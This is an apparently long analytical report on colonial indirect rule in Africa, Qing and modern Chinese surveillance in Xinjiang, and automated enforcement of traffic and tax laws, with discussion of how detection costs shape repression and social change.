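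British practice also varied with the kind of society the British had conquered. A shorter account by Müller-Crepon for the African Economic History Network, also titled *Continuity or Change?*, reports that areas with centralised precolonial states had larger districts, fewer British administrators, richer native treasuries and chiefs of higher official rank. Comparable French records show no such pattern, or the reverse. Only the British evidence, then, fits the argument of Gerring and colleagues that rulers delegate more readily to centralised societies.

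Richens found no such effect when he compared whole colonies, but his averages leave out a clear contrast within Nigeria. In the north, the number of Africans per administrator stayed just above 60,000 between 1912 and 1938. In the less centralised south, it fell from about 60,000 to 45,000, and the south also had many more police. Southern cocoa brought in more revenue, but the government moved money from south to north, so a shortage of funds does not fully explain why the emirates had fewer administrators for their population. Part of the reason was apparently that the emirs could do work that southern chiefs could not.

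The difference between the empires has lasted. Neupert-Wentz and Müller-Crepon compared anthropological records from around the time of colonisation with experts' descriptions of 566 ethnic groups' institutions today. Groups that had complex institutions in the past tended to have them still, but almost only in former British colonies. French rule seems to have done the most damage to governing bodies, such as councils and courts with separate duties. A royal title could return after independence without its former powers.

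### The warrant chiefs and the Women's War

The British model worked worst in south-eastern Nigeria, where most Igbo communities had no kings and British officers usually had no chief to deal with. Villages governed themselves through assemblies, elders, kinship groups, title societies and women's associations. *African Political Institutions and the Impact of Colonialism* (Bolt, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) describes village groups with elaborate councils and two rival halves that kept each other in check.

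The British created chiefs by giving selected men a warrant to sit in a native court. These warrant chiefs judged cases, passed on government orders and supplied labour for roads. Some had been respected elders, but others were men who had dealt with the British early. The chiefs' authority came from the colonial government, and villagers had no regular way to remove them. Many chiefs used the courts to enrich themselves and their followers.

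In 1926 and 1927 officials counted the men of the region, and in 1928 the government began to tax them. Late in 1929 a British officer ordered a new count that would include women, children and livestock. At Oloko the warrant chief, Okugo, sent a schoolteacher to do the counting, and the teacher told a widow named Nwanyeruwa to count her people, goats and sheep. She quarrelled with him and told other women. Because the count of the men had led to a tax, the women concluded that the government was about to tax them too.

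Thousands of women surrounded Okugo's compound, singing and demanding that he give up his cap of office. This was an established way for women to punish a man who had wronged them. The protests spread across much of the south-east, where women made warrant chiefs surrender their caps and attacked native courts and European trading posts. Soldiers and police fired on the crowds and killed about fifty women.

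The Women's War, as Igbo speakers called it, had made a system meant to save money expensive to run. The British then held inquiries, commissioned studies of local institutions and, in the early 1930s, replaced the warrant chiefs with councils and larger courts closer to the old village and clan arrangements. The women did not get everything they wanted, since men filled almost all the new posts.

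Official ignorance had harmed these communities. The British failed to recognise the village assemblies, so they appointed new men over them without realising how much they were overriding. Better knowledge after 1929 led to somewhat less interference. The same events also show why people feared official knowledge. One count had already led to a tax, and the women acted before a second count could lead to another.

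### Local despots and local councils

The political scientist Mahmood Mamdani made the most influential case that indirect rule did such harm across the continent. In *Citizen and Subject* (1996) he called indirect rule "decentralized despotism". He wrote that the British had presumed "a king at the center of every polity". Chiefs could make rules, judge people who broke them, collect taxes and demand forced labour. The colonial government protected the chiefs from the people they governed, so on his account the autonomy that survived belonged to the chiefs rather than their communities.

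Bolt and colleagues tested the claim using data on 463 local government units in eleven British territories. Their data on precolonial institutions came from anthropological studies, and most of their colonial data came from reports that district officers sent to Lord Hailey in the late 1940s. Only 17 per cent of the local authorities consisted of a chief alone, while 35 per cent had both a chief and a council and 48 per cent had only a council. Chiefs who ruled alone were mostly in the few places where precolonial rulers had faced little constraint.

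The councils seem to have had some real influence. Most members held hereditary titles or were chosen by the people, and chiefs or British officials appointed few of them. Authorities with a legally recognised council also spent a smaller share of their money on officials' salaries. Bolt and colleagues argue that inventing powerful chiefs usually did the British more harm than good, because it caused discontent and expensive revolts.

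These findings count strongly against the idea that the British put a despot in every district. They are weaker evidence for the years before 1930, because the reports date from almost two decades after the Women's War, and colonial governments had been adding councils since then. A survey of south-eastern Nigeria in 1925 would have found warrant chiefs. The district officers were also reporting on a system they ran themselves. And a council of elders could treat young people, women and newcomers as harshly as a single chief could.

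People's power to remove a bad chief varied greatly. In the Gold Coast, the people had removed, or "destooled", a chief in two-thirds of the native authorities in Hailey's survey. None of the replies from Kenya mentioned a removal. Kenya's appointed headmen had little basis in older institutions, so Mamdani's description fits Kenya better than the Gold Coast.

Tax records from around 1948 show how far local governments in Nigeria, the Gold Coast, Nyasaland and Kenya could act for themselves. Their native treasuries collected an average of about 39 pence a head. Those that drew up their own budgets collected about 17 pence a head more than those where the district officer wrote all or part of the budget, after adjusting for cash crops, railways and distance from large cities. Authorities with a chief and a council collected about 13 pence a head more than those with only a council.

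Self-government may have made people more willing to pay taxes, but officials also gave more freedom to authorities that already had money. Under a 1937 memorandum in Nyasaland, the government would not hand over a service to a local authority until the local budget could cover its full cost. A poor community could therefore have its own chief and court but little control over its schools or clinics.

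### Custom and tribe

Colonial courts were supposed to apply local custom, so someone had to define it. Historians such as Terence Ranger and Martin Chanock argued that officials and their African informants turned flexible practices into fixed "customary law". Older men often had the best access to officials, and they could claim that any rule giving them more control over women, younger men and land was ancient custom.

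Berry agrees that much of this tradition was new, but she disputes that it became rigid. Officials wanted fixed rules but lacked the power to impose them. When they asked about custom, they got conflicting answers, and each answer gave somebody a reason to reopen a dispute. Richens quotes an official in the Gold Coast who complained that making new traditions had reached "the status of a rural industry".

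Land cases were especially costly. As cocoa made land more valuable, chiefs went to court over boundaries, and farmers ultimately paid the legal bills. The effects may have lasted. A later study of Akwapim in Ghana, which Richens also cites, found that people without local political connections were much more likely to lose land while it lay fallow, so even a family living entirely under customary law could have little security.

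Boundaries between peoples may have hardened even where people could still argue about what custom required. Before colonial rule, many Maasai herders in Kenya had taken refuge with neighbouring farmers. The British drew and policed borders between Maasai and Kikuyu territory, separating communities that had overlapped. In western Nigeria, officials placed the Yoruba states under the ruler of Oyo, although Ibadan had been stronger than Oyo since the 1850s. A senior official in Northern Rhodesia noted with satisfaction in 1929 that his government had "created" a tribal organisation in five years.

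The evidence that indirect rule strengthened ethnic identity in the long run is weaker. In *The Mechanisms of Direct and Indirect Rule* (2020), Letsa and Wilfahrt compared people on either side of a border between formerly British and French territory. Those on the formerly British side were more likely to take part in local affairs and to see local institutions as legitimate, but the evidence on ethnic identity and the power of chiefs was mixed.

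Richens found that colonies with more administrators per person grew faster after independence, and that the relationship was stronger where precolonial societies had been less centralised. He estimated that Sierra Leone would have grown about one percentage point faster each year if the British had employed as many administrators per person there as the French did in neighbouring Guinea. He compared only about thirty countries, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But we would expect this pattern if indirect rule did the most damage where officials had to invent the authorities they ruled through.

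### Slavery and the cooperation of elites

Slaves had the most to lose when a weak government left local society alone. Richens, citing the historian Martin Klein, explains that the French tolerated slavery, and even slave trading, after conquering West Africa because they needed African elites to cooperate. Many of those elites owned slaves and drew part of their wealth and authority from owning them.

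In 1905 the French banned the sale of people in West Africa. That year slaves began to leave their masters in large numbers around Banamba, in what is now Mali, and many walked back to the regions where raiders had captured them. Officials at first tried to slow the departures but later mostly allowed them. The colony had too few officials to free the slaves or to hold them, and the slaves achieved much of their emancipation themselves.

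The British made a similar bargain in Northern Nigeria. From 1901 the courts no longer recognised slavery as a legal status, and the government declared children born after March of that year free. But Lugard feared that sudden emancipation would ruin the aristocracy through which he meant to govern. His officials discouraged slaves from running away and expected many to buy their freedom in the emirs' courts. Slavery did not become fully illegal there until 1936.

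## Xinjiang from Qing indirect rule to digital surveillance

Britain kept the emirs of Northern Nigeria because they collected taxes and settled disputes at little cost. The Qing dynasty had made a similar arrangement in Central Asia about 140 years earlier. In 1759 its armies conquered the oasis towns around the Taklamakan desert, in what is now southern Xinjiang in north-western China. The people there were mostly Turkic-speaking Muslims, ancestors of today's Uyghurs. States based in China have ruled the towns for most of the time since. The Qing at first governed them with local Muslim officials and a few thousand soldiers. Since about 2016, the Chinese government has used some of the most intensive monitoring in the world there.

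### Begs and Islamic judges

The Qing governed the towns through begs, influential local Muslims whom they appointed as officials. A hakim beg, or governor, headed each large town. Other begs managed irrigation, the treasury, tax collection, policing, land deeds or courier stations. A judge called a *qazi* applied Islamic law. Qing officials did not deal directly with ordinary Muslims. The hakim beg decided lawsuits between Muslims on his own authority, and heard a case together with a Qing official when one party was Chinese.

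These governors kept some of the trappings of Islamic rule, as Brophy notes in *Interpreting the Nuances of Historical Texts*, and served beside *ambans*, rotating Manchu and Mongol commissioners. Qing state law applied alongside Islamic law, and *Governing Imperial Borders* (Tian 2012) traces how the balance between the two changed in criminal and civil cases until the dynasty fell in 1911. The Qing generally cared more about serious crime than about marriage and inheritance, which mostly stayed with the Islamic judges.

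Historians usually estimate that the Qing kept only 5,000 or 6,000 soldiers in these southern towns, with larger forces north of the Tianshan mountains. Local taxes could not pay for all these troops, so richer provinces sent silver every year, often 800,000 taels or more (a tael was a little over an ounce). Some officials had doubted since the conquest that the region was worth the money.

The Qianlong emperor forbade a son to follow his father as hakim beg, or governor, of the same town, according to Chen (2017), in *Evolution and effect of Huijiang nobility Akim Beg in Qing dynasty*. He worried that his Muslim governors would become too independent, like the regional warlords who had broken up the Tang empire. The ban also helped expose a Yarkand hakim beg's part in illegal jade sales by a Qing official, Gao Pu. But over the next century, brothers, nephews and even sons succeeded their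 relatives. The court knew who governed its towns but did not consistently enforce the ban on the leading families.

The Qing also needed the begs for defence. Members of an exiled religious family, the Khwajas of Kashgar, resisted Qing rule from the 1820s to the 1860s. *The Action of the Beg Officials in Yarkand* (Kono 2018) examines how the begs helped to defend that city against an invasion in 1830. Because the Qing relied on Muslim officials to hold a Muslim city, they had good reason to leave Islamic law alone, whatever their opinion of it.

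### The new province of 1884

The Qing lost Xinjiang to Muslim rebellions in the 1860s, and Yakub Beg, a Central Asian commander, ruled Kashgar from 1865 until his death in 1877. After Japan invaded Taiwan in 1874, the statesman Li Hongzhang and his allies at court wanted to postpone reconquering Xinjiang and spend the money on a navy. *History of Xinjiang* (2020) treats their dispute with the supporters of frontier defence as a continuation of an argument that began with the conquest of the region in the 1750s. The general Zuo Zongtang won approval for the campaign and retook the region. The court paid heavily for Xinjiang because it valued the region as a barrier against Russia, not as a source of revenue.

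In 1884 the Qing made Xinjiang a province, and county magistrates replaced the hakim begs as the official heads of local government, much as officials had earlier replaced native chiefs in the south-west. The new magistrates seldom spoke the local language, and local elites continued to run everyday government. Reformers opened schools to teach Muslim boys Chinese and the Confucian classics, but many families tried to avoid sending their sons. The court's aims had become more ambitious, but its ability to carry them out had improved much less than the formal changes suggest.

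After the revolution of 1911, Xinjiang's Han Chinese officials governed much as before. For two decades nearly all of them were veterans of the Qing state, according to *Imperial Repertoires in Republican Xinjiang*. Rebels twice founded an East Turkestan republic, in 1933 and 1944, and neither lasted more than about five years. The Communists took control in 1949 and created the Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region in 1955, but its people received less self-government than the name promised. The Communists abolished the Islamic courts and settled large numbers of Han Chinese in the region. Household registration, work units and secret personal files let officials control where people lived and worked. Market reforms loosened these controls after 1979, but the government increased policing again after deadly riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, in July 2009.

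### What the platform recorded

In March 2016 a state-owned military contractor, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, announced that it had won a contract for a program to gather information about people's everyday behaviour and predict terrorism from unusual activity. Xinjiang's police run the resulting system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which they and other officials use through a phone app. The fullest account is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a copy of the app and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse-engineer a version from November 2017. The researchers had no password and never connected to the servers, so they could read the forms that officials filled in but could not see how the central system chose people or how many it flagged.

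The platform linked information from many sources to each person's national identity number. Checkpoints and cameras, some with face recognition, recorded people's movements. Wifi sniffers collected the unique addresses of phones and computers, and "data doors" at some checkpoints did the same as people walked through without knowing it. From July 2016, drivers had to swipe an identity card to buy petrol. The platform also drew on data from electricity meters and parcel deliveries.

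Officials typed in the rest, including a person's height, blood type, religion, bank account, relatives and contacts abroad. In a separate programme, the authorities collected DNA, fingerprints and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65.

The app listed 36 "person types" for special attention. Some concerned religion, such as unofficial imams, people who had gone to Mecca without permission and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Others covered people who had too many children, knew how to weld, had stopped using a smartphone or seldom used their front door. The app also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many programs for getting around censorship. Being related to somebody with a new phone number could be enough to prompt an investigation.

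### From an alert to a detention

Alerts about electricity use followed the usual procedure. An official received the dates of the unusual consumption and the meter reading, visited the household and chose an explanation from a menu that included new appliances, renovation, farm work, tools with no reasonable domestic use and "no explanation". The official then recorded whether the police should investigate further, and why. When a checkpoint matched someone to a list, the instruction could be to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

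People often learned they were on a list only when an alarm sounded. Alim, a former detainee who spoke to Human Rights Watch under a false name, moved about freely for a week after his release and then set off an alarm at the entrance to a shopping mall. The police told him the list changed every day and he had better stay at home. Another man had to explain why WhatsApp was on his phone. His wife sent him the receipt to prove the phone had come with it, but the authorities soon took him to a political education camp.

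Human Rights Watch cited credible estimates that the authorities were holding up to a million of the region's 13 million Turkic Muslims in such camps. The app does not show how many were there because of an alert. Human Rights Watch's *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) uses a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees to connect the platform with detentions, and concludes that the program selected people arbitrarily.

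Most of the behaviour that the app treated as suspicious had nothing to do with religion or ethnicity, and the system seems to have collected data on everybody in Xinjiang. A Han Chinese family with a high electricity bill could presumably trigger an alert too. But the official who answered the alert worked under rules aimed at Muslim practice. The UN human rights office's assessment of the region (OHCHR, 2022) describes a list of 75 signs of religious extremism, which local authorities reportedly began distributing in December 2014. The signs included young men with big beards and people who suddenly gave up alcohol. The assessment also examines a 2017 regional regulation that banned "irregular beards" and counted deliberate interference with family planning policy as a form of extremism, so a Muslim couple who broke a rule about family size could face far more than the ordinary penalty.

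Courts handled cases that officials considered serious, while an administrative procedure sent people in "minor" cases to closed re-education centres. OHCHR found the distinction unclear because the same conduct often appeared in both categories. A resident who read the law still could not tell in advance what was safe.

### The government's account and the more recent evidence

The Chinese government describes all this as a lawful response to terrorism. Attackers killed many people in these years, including at a market in Urumqi in 2014, and some Uyghurs joined armed groups in Syria and Afghanistan. In a white paper of March 2019, the government reported that since 2014 the authorities in Xinjiang had broken up 1,588 violent gangs, arrested 12,995 terrorists and seized 2,052 explosive devices. It said that the camps were vocational training centres, where people guilty of minor offences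 received education instead of punishment, and that the region had had no terrorist attacks since 2016.

Outsiders can do little to check these numbers, because the government controls information about violence in Xinjiang. The same government white paper reported that the authorities had punished 30,645 people for illegal religious activities, more than twice the number arrested as terrorists, which suggests that their purpose went beyond fighting terrorism.

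OHCHR concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. It was more cautious about the technology. ASIS International's *UN Investigation Finds Human Rights Violations* quotes it referring to an "alleged" surveillance system and to what "available descriptions suggest". China's mission to the UN rejected every accusation in a long rebuttal, as the South China Morning Post reported in *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*.

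More recent research has added little direct evidence from inside the platform. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared it with five other AI systems, in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel and Russia. They identified recurring features that make such systems useful for repression, including the use of administrative records for policing and officials who ignored the procedures meant to keep a human in control. They worked from public sources and acknowledge gaps in the information on secretive systems. Most details of how the platform operated still come from 2017 and 2018, and it may work differently now.

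### Policy, technology and labour

The government hardened its policy before the platform existed. It began its "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism in May 2014, almost two years before the contractor announced the program. In 2016 a new party secretary, Chen Quanguo, arrived from Tibet, where he had used dense networks of street-corner police stations. He called for surveillance with "no blind spots, no gaps, no blanks unfilled".

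Comparing Xinjiang with other regions of China also suggests that aims mattered more than equipment. Police across the country were building systems with the same basic designs, but no other region had compelled its whole population to give biometric samples on such a scale, and none put a comparable share of its people in camps. The comparison is imperfect because Xinjiang also had more of the equipment.

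Technology did make the policy cheaper. Under Mao the police could confine people to their registered district without computers, but the economy could not function normally under such restrictions. Human Rights Watch argues that the checkpoints and the platform let the authorities restore much of that control while most workers still travelled freely. Officials could stop one man at the edge of his county and let his neighbour through. In terms of the inequality in the first section, the government already valued conformity highly, and the technology reduced the costs of detection and enforcement.

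People still did much of the work. From 2014 the Xinjiang authorities sent 200,000 cadres from government offices, state companies and public institutions to visit households regularly and report on them. In October 2016 they began a campaign called "Becoming Family", in which officials had to stay in Muslims' homes. Human Rights Watch found no sign that families could refuse. One official lamented that colleagues had worked so hard to meet the platform's requirements that their eyes were red.

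The central system seems to have been fairly simple. Much of it consisted of conditional rules, such as one that triggered an investigation if the driver of a car was not its registered owner. The platform also apparently did not share data with other provinces. When it lost track of a phone, the official could choose "has left Xinjiang" from the menu, an option that such sharing would have made unnecessary.

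The app also monitored officials, recording their location when they submitted a report and scoring them on the tasks they completed. Their superiors could use this information to supervise them, much as the Spanish Crown had used mercury sales to supervise its officials. During the campaign, the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal. Even a cadre who doubted that a high electricity bill was suspicious therefore had a strong personal reason to refer the case to the police.

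Xinjiang was extreme, but surveillance elsewhere in China also relies on people. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that its effectiveness depends chiefly on the Communist Party's organisation, including the police and a large network of informants, and less on advanced technology. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, also describe digital technology merging with grassroots organisations. A government without such a network could buy the same cameras and learn much less from them.

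### A test of better information

The government's aims in Xinjiang changed in the same years as its access to information, so events there cannot show the effect of information alone. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) tries to isolate that effect by comparing counties across China that received similar surveillance technology at different times.

Xu considers a dictator who faces two groups of discontented citizens: a few radicals, who are likely to organise a protest, and many moderates, who are cheaper to satisfy. A protest is dangerous only if both groups join. The ruler can keep the moderates at home by providing welfare and public services to everybody, which does not require knowing who is who. The ruler can also arrest the radicals, but they are hard to identify because people hide their opinions from a government that might punish them. The ruler therefore prefers welfare until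 the chance of finding the radicals is high enough to make arrests cheaper.

An example with invented numbers shows how the switch happens. Suppose that 1,000 people are discontented and 50 of them are radicals. Welfare costs one unit per person, or 1,000 in all. An arrest costs ten units, and the police can prevent the protest by holding 40 radicals. If only one suspect in five is a radical, the police must arrest 200 people at a cost of 2,000, so the ruler pays for welfare and arrests nobody. If four in five are radicals, 50 arrests are enough and cost 500, so the ruler chooses arrests. Better information has made each arrest more accurate, but 50 people are now in prison, ten of them by mistake, and everyone has lost the welfare. The two methods cost the same when two suspects in five are radicals, and the ruler switches to arrests once the share rises above that.

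To test the idea, Xu used the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system. The first phase, completed in 2005, built population databases, identity checks at hotels and stations, and internet monitoring. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system notified the local police. The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties and districts, in three waves that ended in 2012. Xu used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing changes in places that had a completed system with changes over the same years in places that did not. This method removes fixed differences between the two groups, but assumes that they would have followed the same trend without the system.

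After the first phase, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more in the counties with completed systems, depending on the statistical model. Welfare spending grew more slowly there, with an average difference of about 31 million yuan per county, slightly more than the extra 29 million yuan for security.

For the camera phase, Xu counted 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. Each pilot county arrested about 0.1 more activists a year than the other counties did. The average for all counties was 0.13, so political arrests nearly doubled, but the increase amounts to about one more arrest every ten years in a county that has, on average, half a million inhabitants. The result held without Xinjiang, Tibet and Beijing, the most heavily policed places, although one of the two estimates fell by half.

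The evidence on arrests is more convincing than the evidence on spending, because the pilot counties and the others had followed almost the same trend before the last wave of cameras. The spending data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase. Xu also used awards for excellent work, which about 40 prefectures received, to identify the places that had finished, and a police force keen enough to win an award might have increased its budget anyway. Chinese local governments tend to spend more on digital surveillance after many protests, especially violent ones, which makes it harder to separate cause from effect. Xu found that earlier political arrests did not predict which counties became pilots, which reduces this problem for the evidence on cameras.

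The evidence that surveillance replaced public services is weaker. Hospital beds grew by 2.4 per cent less in the pilot counties, but school enrolment and welfare centres did not clearly change. Xu also counts slower growth in grain, cotton and oil crops as a sign of reduced support for farmers, but towns expanding over farmland in the counties that got cameras could explain it just as well.

Surveillance may also lose some of its effect over time. The gap in arrests between the two groups had closed by 2017, perhaps because the police had already arrested most dissidents or people had learned to hide. Chen and Zhan found in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring in China makes people more likely to follow everyday rules, but that the effect fades as they get used to being monitored and reconsider the risk of disobeying.

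Xu's model fits Xinjiang only in part. Under the model, a ruler with better information represses fewer people, and targets them more accurately, than one without it. The Xinjiang authorities had more information than any other local government in China, yet they detained people on a vast scale. Accurate targeting depends on having a definite idea of whom to look for. Officials instructed the police in writing to detain everyone "who ought to be taken", and the criteria were so broad that more data produced more suspects.

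### Visibility without neutrality

Xu's arrests and the camps do not show what visibility alone does to a community. The Xinjiang authorities wanted Muslims to pray, dress and raise their children differently, and they used the platform for that purpose. No independent court could review an alert, and people often did not know the rules. An enforcer of neutral rules, as usually understood, would publish its rules, apply them equally and have no interest in how anyone prayed. Qing officials mostly lacked both the information and the wish to transform Muslim life, while the present government has a great deal of both. Neither period had a ruler who saw nearly everything and still had no objection to how the community lived.

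The platform collected records of petrol, parcels and electricity from everybody, and most of the criteria applied to them mentioned no group. An official could add a new type of suspicious person by changing a line in a list, without installing another camera. If a community were already fully visible to a superintelligent enforcer, much would therefore depend on who could change the list.

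## Automated enforcement of ordinary laws

In Xinjiang the government's aims changed along with its technology, so it is hard to isolate the effect of better detection. Traffic and tax laws offer a better test. Police have always missed most speeding, and a speed limit can stay the same for decades while the equipment that enforces it improves. The limit also applies to every driver, regardless of religion or language.

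### One speed limit and 52 programs

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, an experiment presented in 2013, the American academics Lisa Shay, Gregory Conti, Woodrow Hartzog and John Nelson asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the programmers as third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. The students had two weeks to write programs that found violations and issued mock tickets. All the programs used the same data on the speed of a Toyota Prius during an hour-long commute and the speed limits along its route.

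One group of students had to implement the letter of the law, which meant counting every violation. Another group worked from a written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy.

Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that, for the same drive, some students' programs issued no tickets and others issued one for every reading above the limit. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) later reported in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that a typical driver could receive more than 500 tickets in an hour. At most two police cars watched that route on a given day, and often none did. Students who followed the letter of the law were especially likely to issue far more tickets than a police officer would. The specification reduced the differences between programs but did not eliminate them.

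Much of the disagreement was about how long a single offence lasts. The question hardly comes up when an officer takes a radar reading and pulls the driver over. But a sensor in the car keeps taking readings, so a programmer has to decide whether sixty in a row are one offence or sixty.

Suppose a sensor takes one speed reading a second on a road with a limit of 30 miles per hour. A driver exceeds the limit in four separate stretches that total ten minutes. She never goes above 33 in three of them and briefly reaches 38 in the other.

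| How the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading above the limit | 600 |
| One for each unbroken stretch above the limit | 4 |
| One for each stretch that goes more than 5 mph over | 1 |
| One for each stretch that goes more than 10 mph over | 0 |

If the sensor took two readings a second, the program in the top row would issue 1,200 tickets for the same driving.

Police officers also make allowances for things that the law's wording ignores. Most tolerate speeds 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit. In the experiment, the Prius exceeded the limit on hills even with cruise control set to the limit, so a driver could break the law while trying to obey it. Legislators could leave out such details because they expected officers to stop a few drivers and use their judgement. A program applies the wording to every second of every journey, so somebody has to settle the details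 beforehand. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) finds a similar problem in European traffic regulations, where numerical rules written in ordinary language can have strange mathematical consequences. Writing the rules in something closer to computer code would not expose all of these consequences.

The experiment used one car and one commute, and the programmers had no legal training. A government would presumably notice a program that issued 500 tickets an hour, but it would still have to choose among less extreme versions. Each choice would change how many people were counted as breaking the law, even though the law's wording stayed the same.

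### Undeclared swimming pools in France

The French tax authority had the easier task of determining whether a property had a swimming pool. Owners in France pay an annual property tax based on a home's estimated rental value, which a permanent pool raises. They have to declare new pools themselves, and many did not. The authority began using software, developed with Google and the consulting firm Capgemini, to find pools in aerial photographs and compare them with its property records. Napoleon's surveyors had recorded who owned each plot, and the photographs now let officials check what owners had built there without visiting.

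In August 2022 the authority announced that it had found 20,356 undeclared pools in a trial in nine departments. They brought in about €10 million in tax, or roughly €490 each. A typical pool added about €200 a year to the owner's tax bill, so the total probably included arrears. The authority then extended the system to the rest of metropolitan France, where it expected to collect about €40 million in 2023.

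According to press reports earlier in 2022, the software had an error rate of about 30 per cent and had mistaken solar panels for pools. Tax officials checked the results before sending bills, so the errors were more of a nuisance for them than for homeowners. If the bills had gone out automatically, thousands of people might have had to prove that they did not own a pool.

Owners who had declared their pools gained from the new system, since they no longer paid a tax that their neighbours avoided. Town councils also gained, because they receive most of the property tax. The authority did not have to raise the rate or pass a harsher law. No community's way of life depended on keeping pools undeclared.

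Better detection can also change behaviour without severe punishment. Hertie School's *Study shows pronounced learning effect among drivers* describes research by the economist Christian Traxler and others on a camera system that records every car on a stretch of road. The police issued tickets only to cars travelling more than 14 kilometres per hour over the limit. Drivers who received a ticket slowed down afterwards, and a fine of 35 euros worked as well as one of 70. They seem to have responded to learning that the system would catch them. A government that relies on harsh penalties because it catches few offenders may therefore need only mild ones once it can detect offences reliably.

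### Keeping some inefficiency on purpose

Hartzog and his co-authors nevertheless concluded that governments should keep some inefficiency in law enforcement. Their 2015 article divides enforcement into surveillance, analysis (deciding who committed an act and whether they are guilty) and action, which usually means punishment. They argue that a government that automates one of these stages should preserve human judgement or deliberate delay in another. In the cost example from the first section, this would mean keeping one cost of enforcement high after technology has lowered another.

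Critics of automated enforcement argue that legislators wrote most laws on the assumption that enforcement would be expensive and officers would sometimes be lenient. They also argue that the designers of automated systems cannot foresee every circumstance. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may have a legal defence of necessity, but a speed camera cannot recognise it. Finally, they believe that people sometimes need to break an unjust law to change it, and that citizens who cannot disobey are no longer choosing to obey.

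In Modesto, California, police officer Steve Silva reviewed about 40 possible red-light violations each day. He rejected roughly a fifth of them, often because the photograph was poor or the car had barely crossed the line. Iowa City went further, requiring an officer to witness a traffic violation in person and issue the ticket on the spot.

Such safeguards are restraints that a city chooses, so it can also abandon them. Silva's review took a few hours a day, and a system that flagged 4,000 cars instead of 40 would need a hundred times as much checking. A city would then have good financial reasons to drop the review, especially if it relied on income from fines. Philadelphia earned $17 million from red-light cameras in 2013.

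### How illegal behaviour becomes acceptable

In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, a July 2026 piece on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney make a broader case for gaps in enforcement. They point out that many people once considered same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana use immoral, and the law forbade both. Opinion changed before the law did, so for a time both were widely accepted but still illegal. They argue that these changes could happen only because a counterculture had been able to experiment and let others see the results, which would have been much harder if AI systems had detected every offence.

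The argument predates current AI. In *The Value of Breaking the Law*, Schneier (2013) quoted an essay that used Minnesota as an example. The state legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, but its sodomy laws had effectively made homosexuality illegal until 2001. According to the essay, voters were unlikely to have approved of relationships they had never seen.

Penney and Schneier also expect surveillance to discourage legal behaviour. People tend to censor themselves and conform when they are unsure what a system records or who might read the record. A minority could then give up lawful customs that look unusual, even if no official forbids them.

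The central claim is plausible but can't be tested, because nobody can rerun the history of Minnesota with perfect enforcement. Opinion can also change in other ways. One reader of Schneier's 2013 post replied that people could try a forbidden practice in another state or country. Another pointed out that American segregation laws were well enforced until the civil rights movement began to break them on a large scale. The protesters disobeyed in public and expected arrest, so they did not depend on escaping detection, and the arrests won them sympathy.

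Those protesters did need to be physically able to break the law. Hartzog and colleagues discuss the legal scholar Michael Rich's idea of "impossibility structures", such as a device that stops a car from starting when the driver has drunk too much. A sit-in at a segregated lunch counter would still have been possible under a system that only detected and punished disobedience, but not under one that prevented it. Private experimentation is more vulnerable to detection and punishment than open protest is, because most people who tried marijuana or a forbidden relationship were not prepared to go to jail for it.

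### Practical obscurity

People can also be protected when information about them is hard to find. Under the American legal concept of "practical obscurity", a person can have a privacy interest in technically public facts if they are scattered where hardly anyone would look. The Supreme Court relied on it in 1989 in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. A diligent reporter might have found any arrests in local courthouse and police files. The Court held that a single computerised summary was a much greater intrusion, and let the FBI withhold it.

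The legal scholar Harry Surden, whom Hartzog and colleagues quote, explains that society has often relied on the difficulty of searching through large amounts of information to protect anonymity, much as it might rely on a law. When searching becomes easier, people lose that protection, even though no legislature has voted to remove it.

The 1989 decision protected Medico from journalists but not from the FBI, which had already combined the records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court did restrict the government, holding that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's past phone locations. It noted that following someone for so long had once been difficult and costly. But federal agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. The House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this in 2024, but it did not become law in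 that Congress.

Agencies that bought or collected such records once needed analysts to read them. Penney and Schneier argue that AI now does much of this work, including examining the contents of messages and answering complicated questions about where people go. They cite a report that the Department of Homeland Security is rapidly expanding its use of AI-based surveillance, including face recognition and social media monitoring, to track immigrants, dissidents, journalists, legal observers and protesters. Penney and Schneier believe that the real aim of such systems is often social control, although governments say they are for maintaining security and public safety.

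If their description is accurate, the department is choosing whom to watch rather than applying one rule to everybody. The same kind of analysis could also help enforce a neutral rule. A tax office could compare residents' travel and purchases with their declared incomes, and it would find offences that nobody was looking for when the records were made.

### The people whom police ignore

Gaps in enforcement rarely benefit everyone equally. Surveys have found that Black and white Americans use marijuana at similar rates, but for years police arrested Black Americans for possession at more than three times the rate of white Americans. The freedom to experiment that Penney and Schneier value therefore belonged mainly to people the police were not watching. An automatic system that applied the law equally would have taken that freedom from white users too, but it would have ended the unjust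 disparity in arrests.

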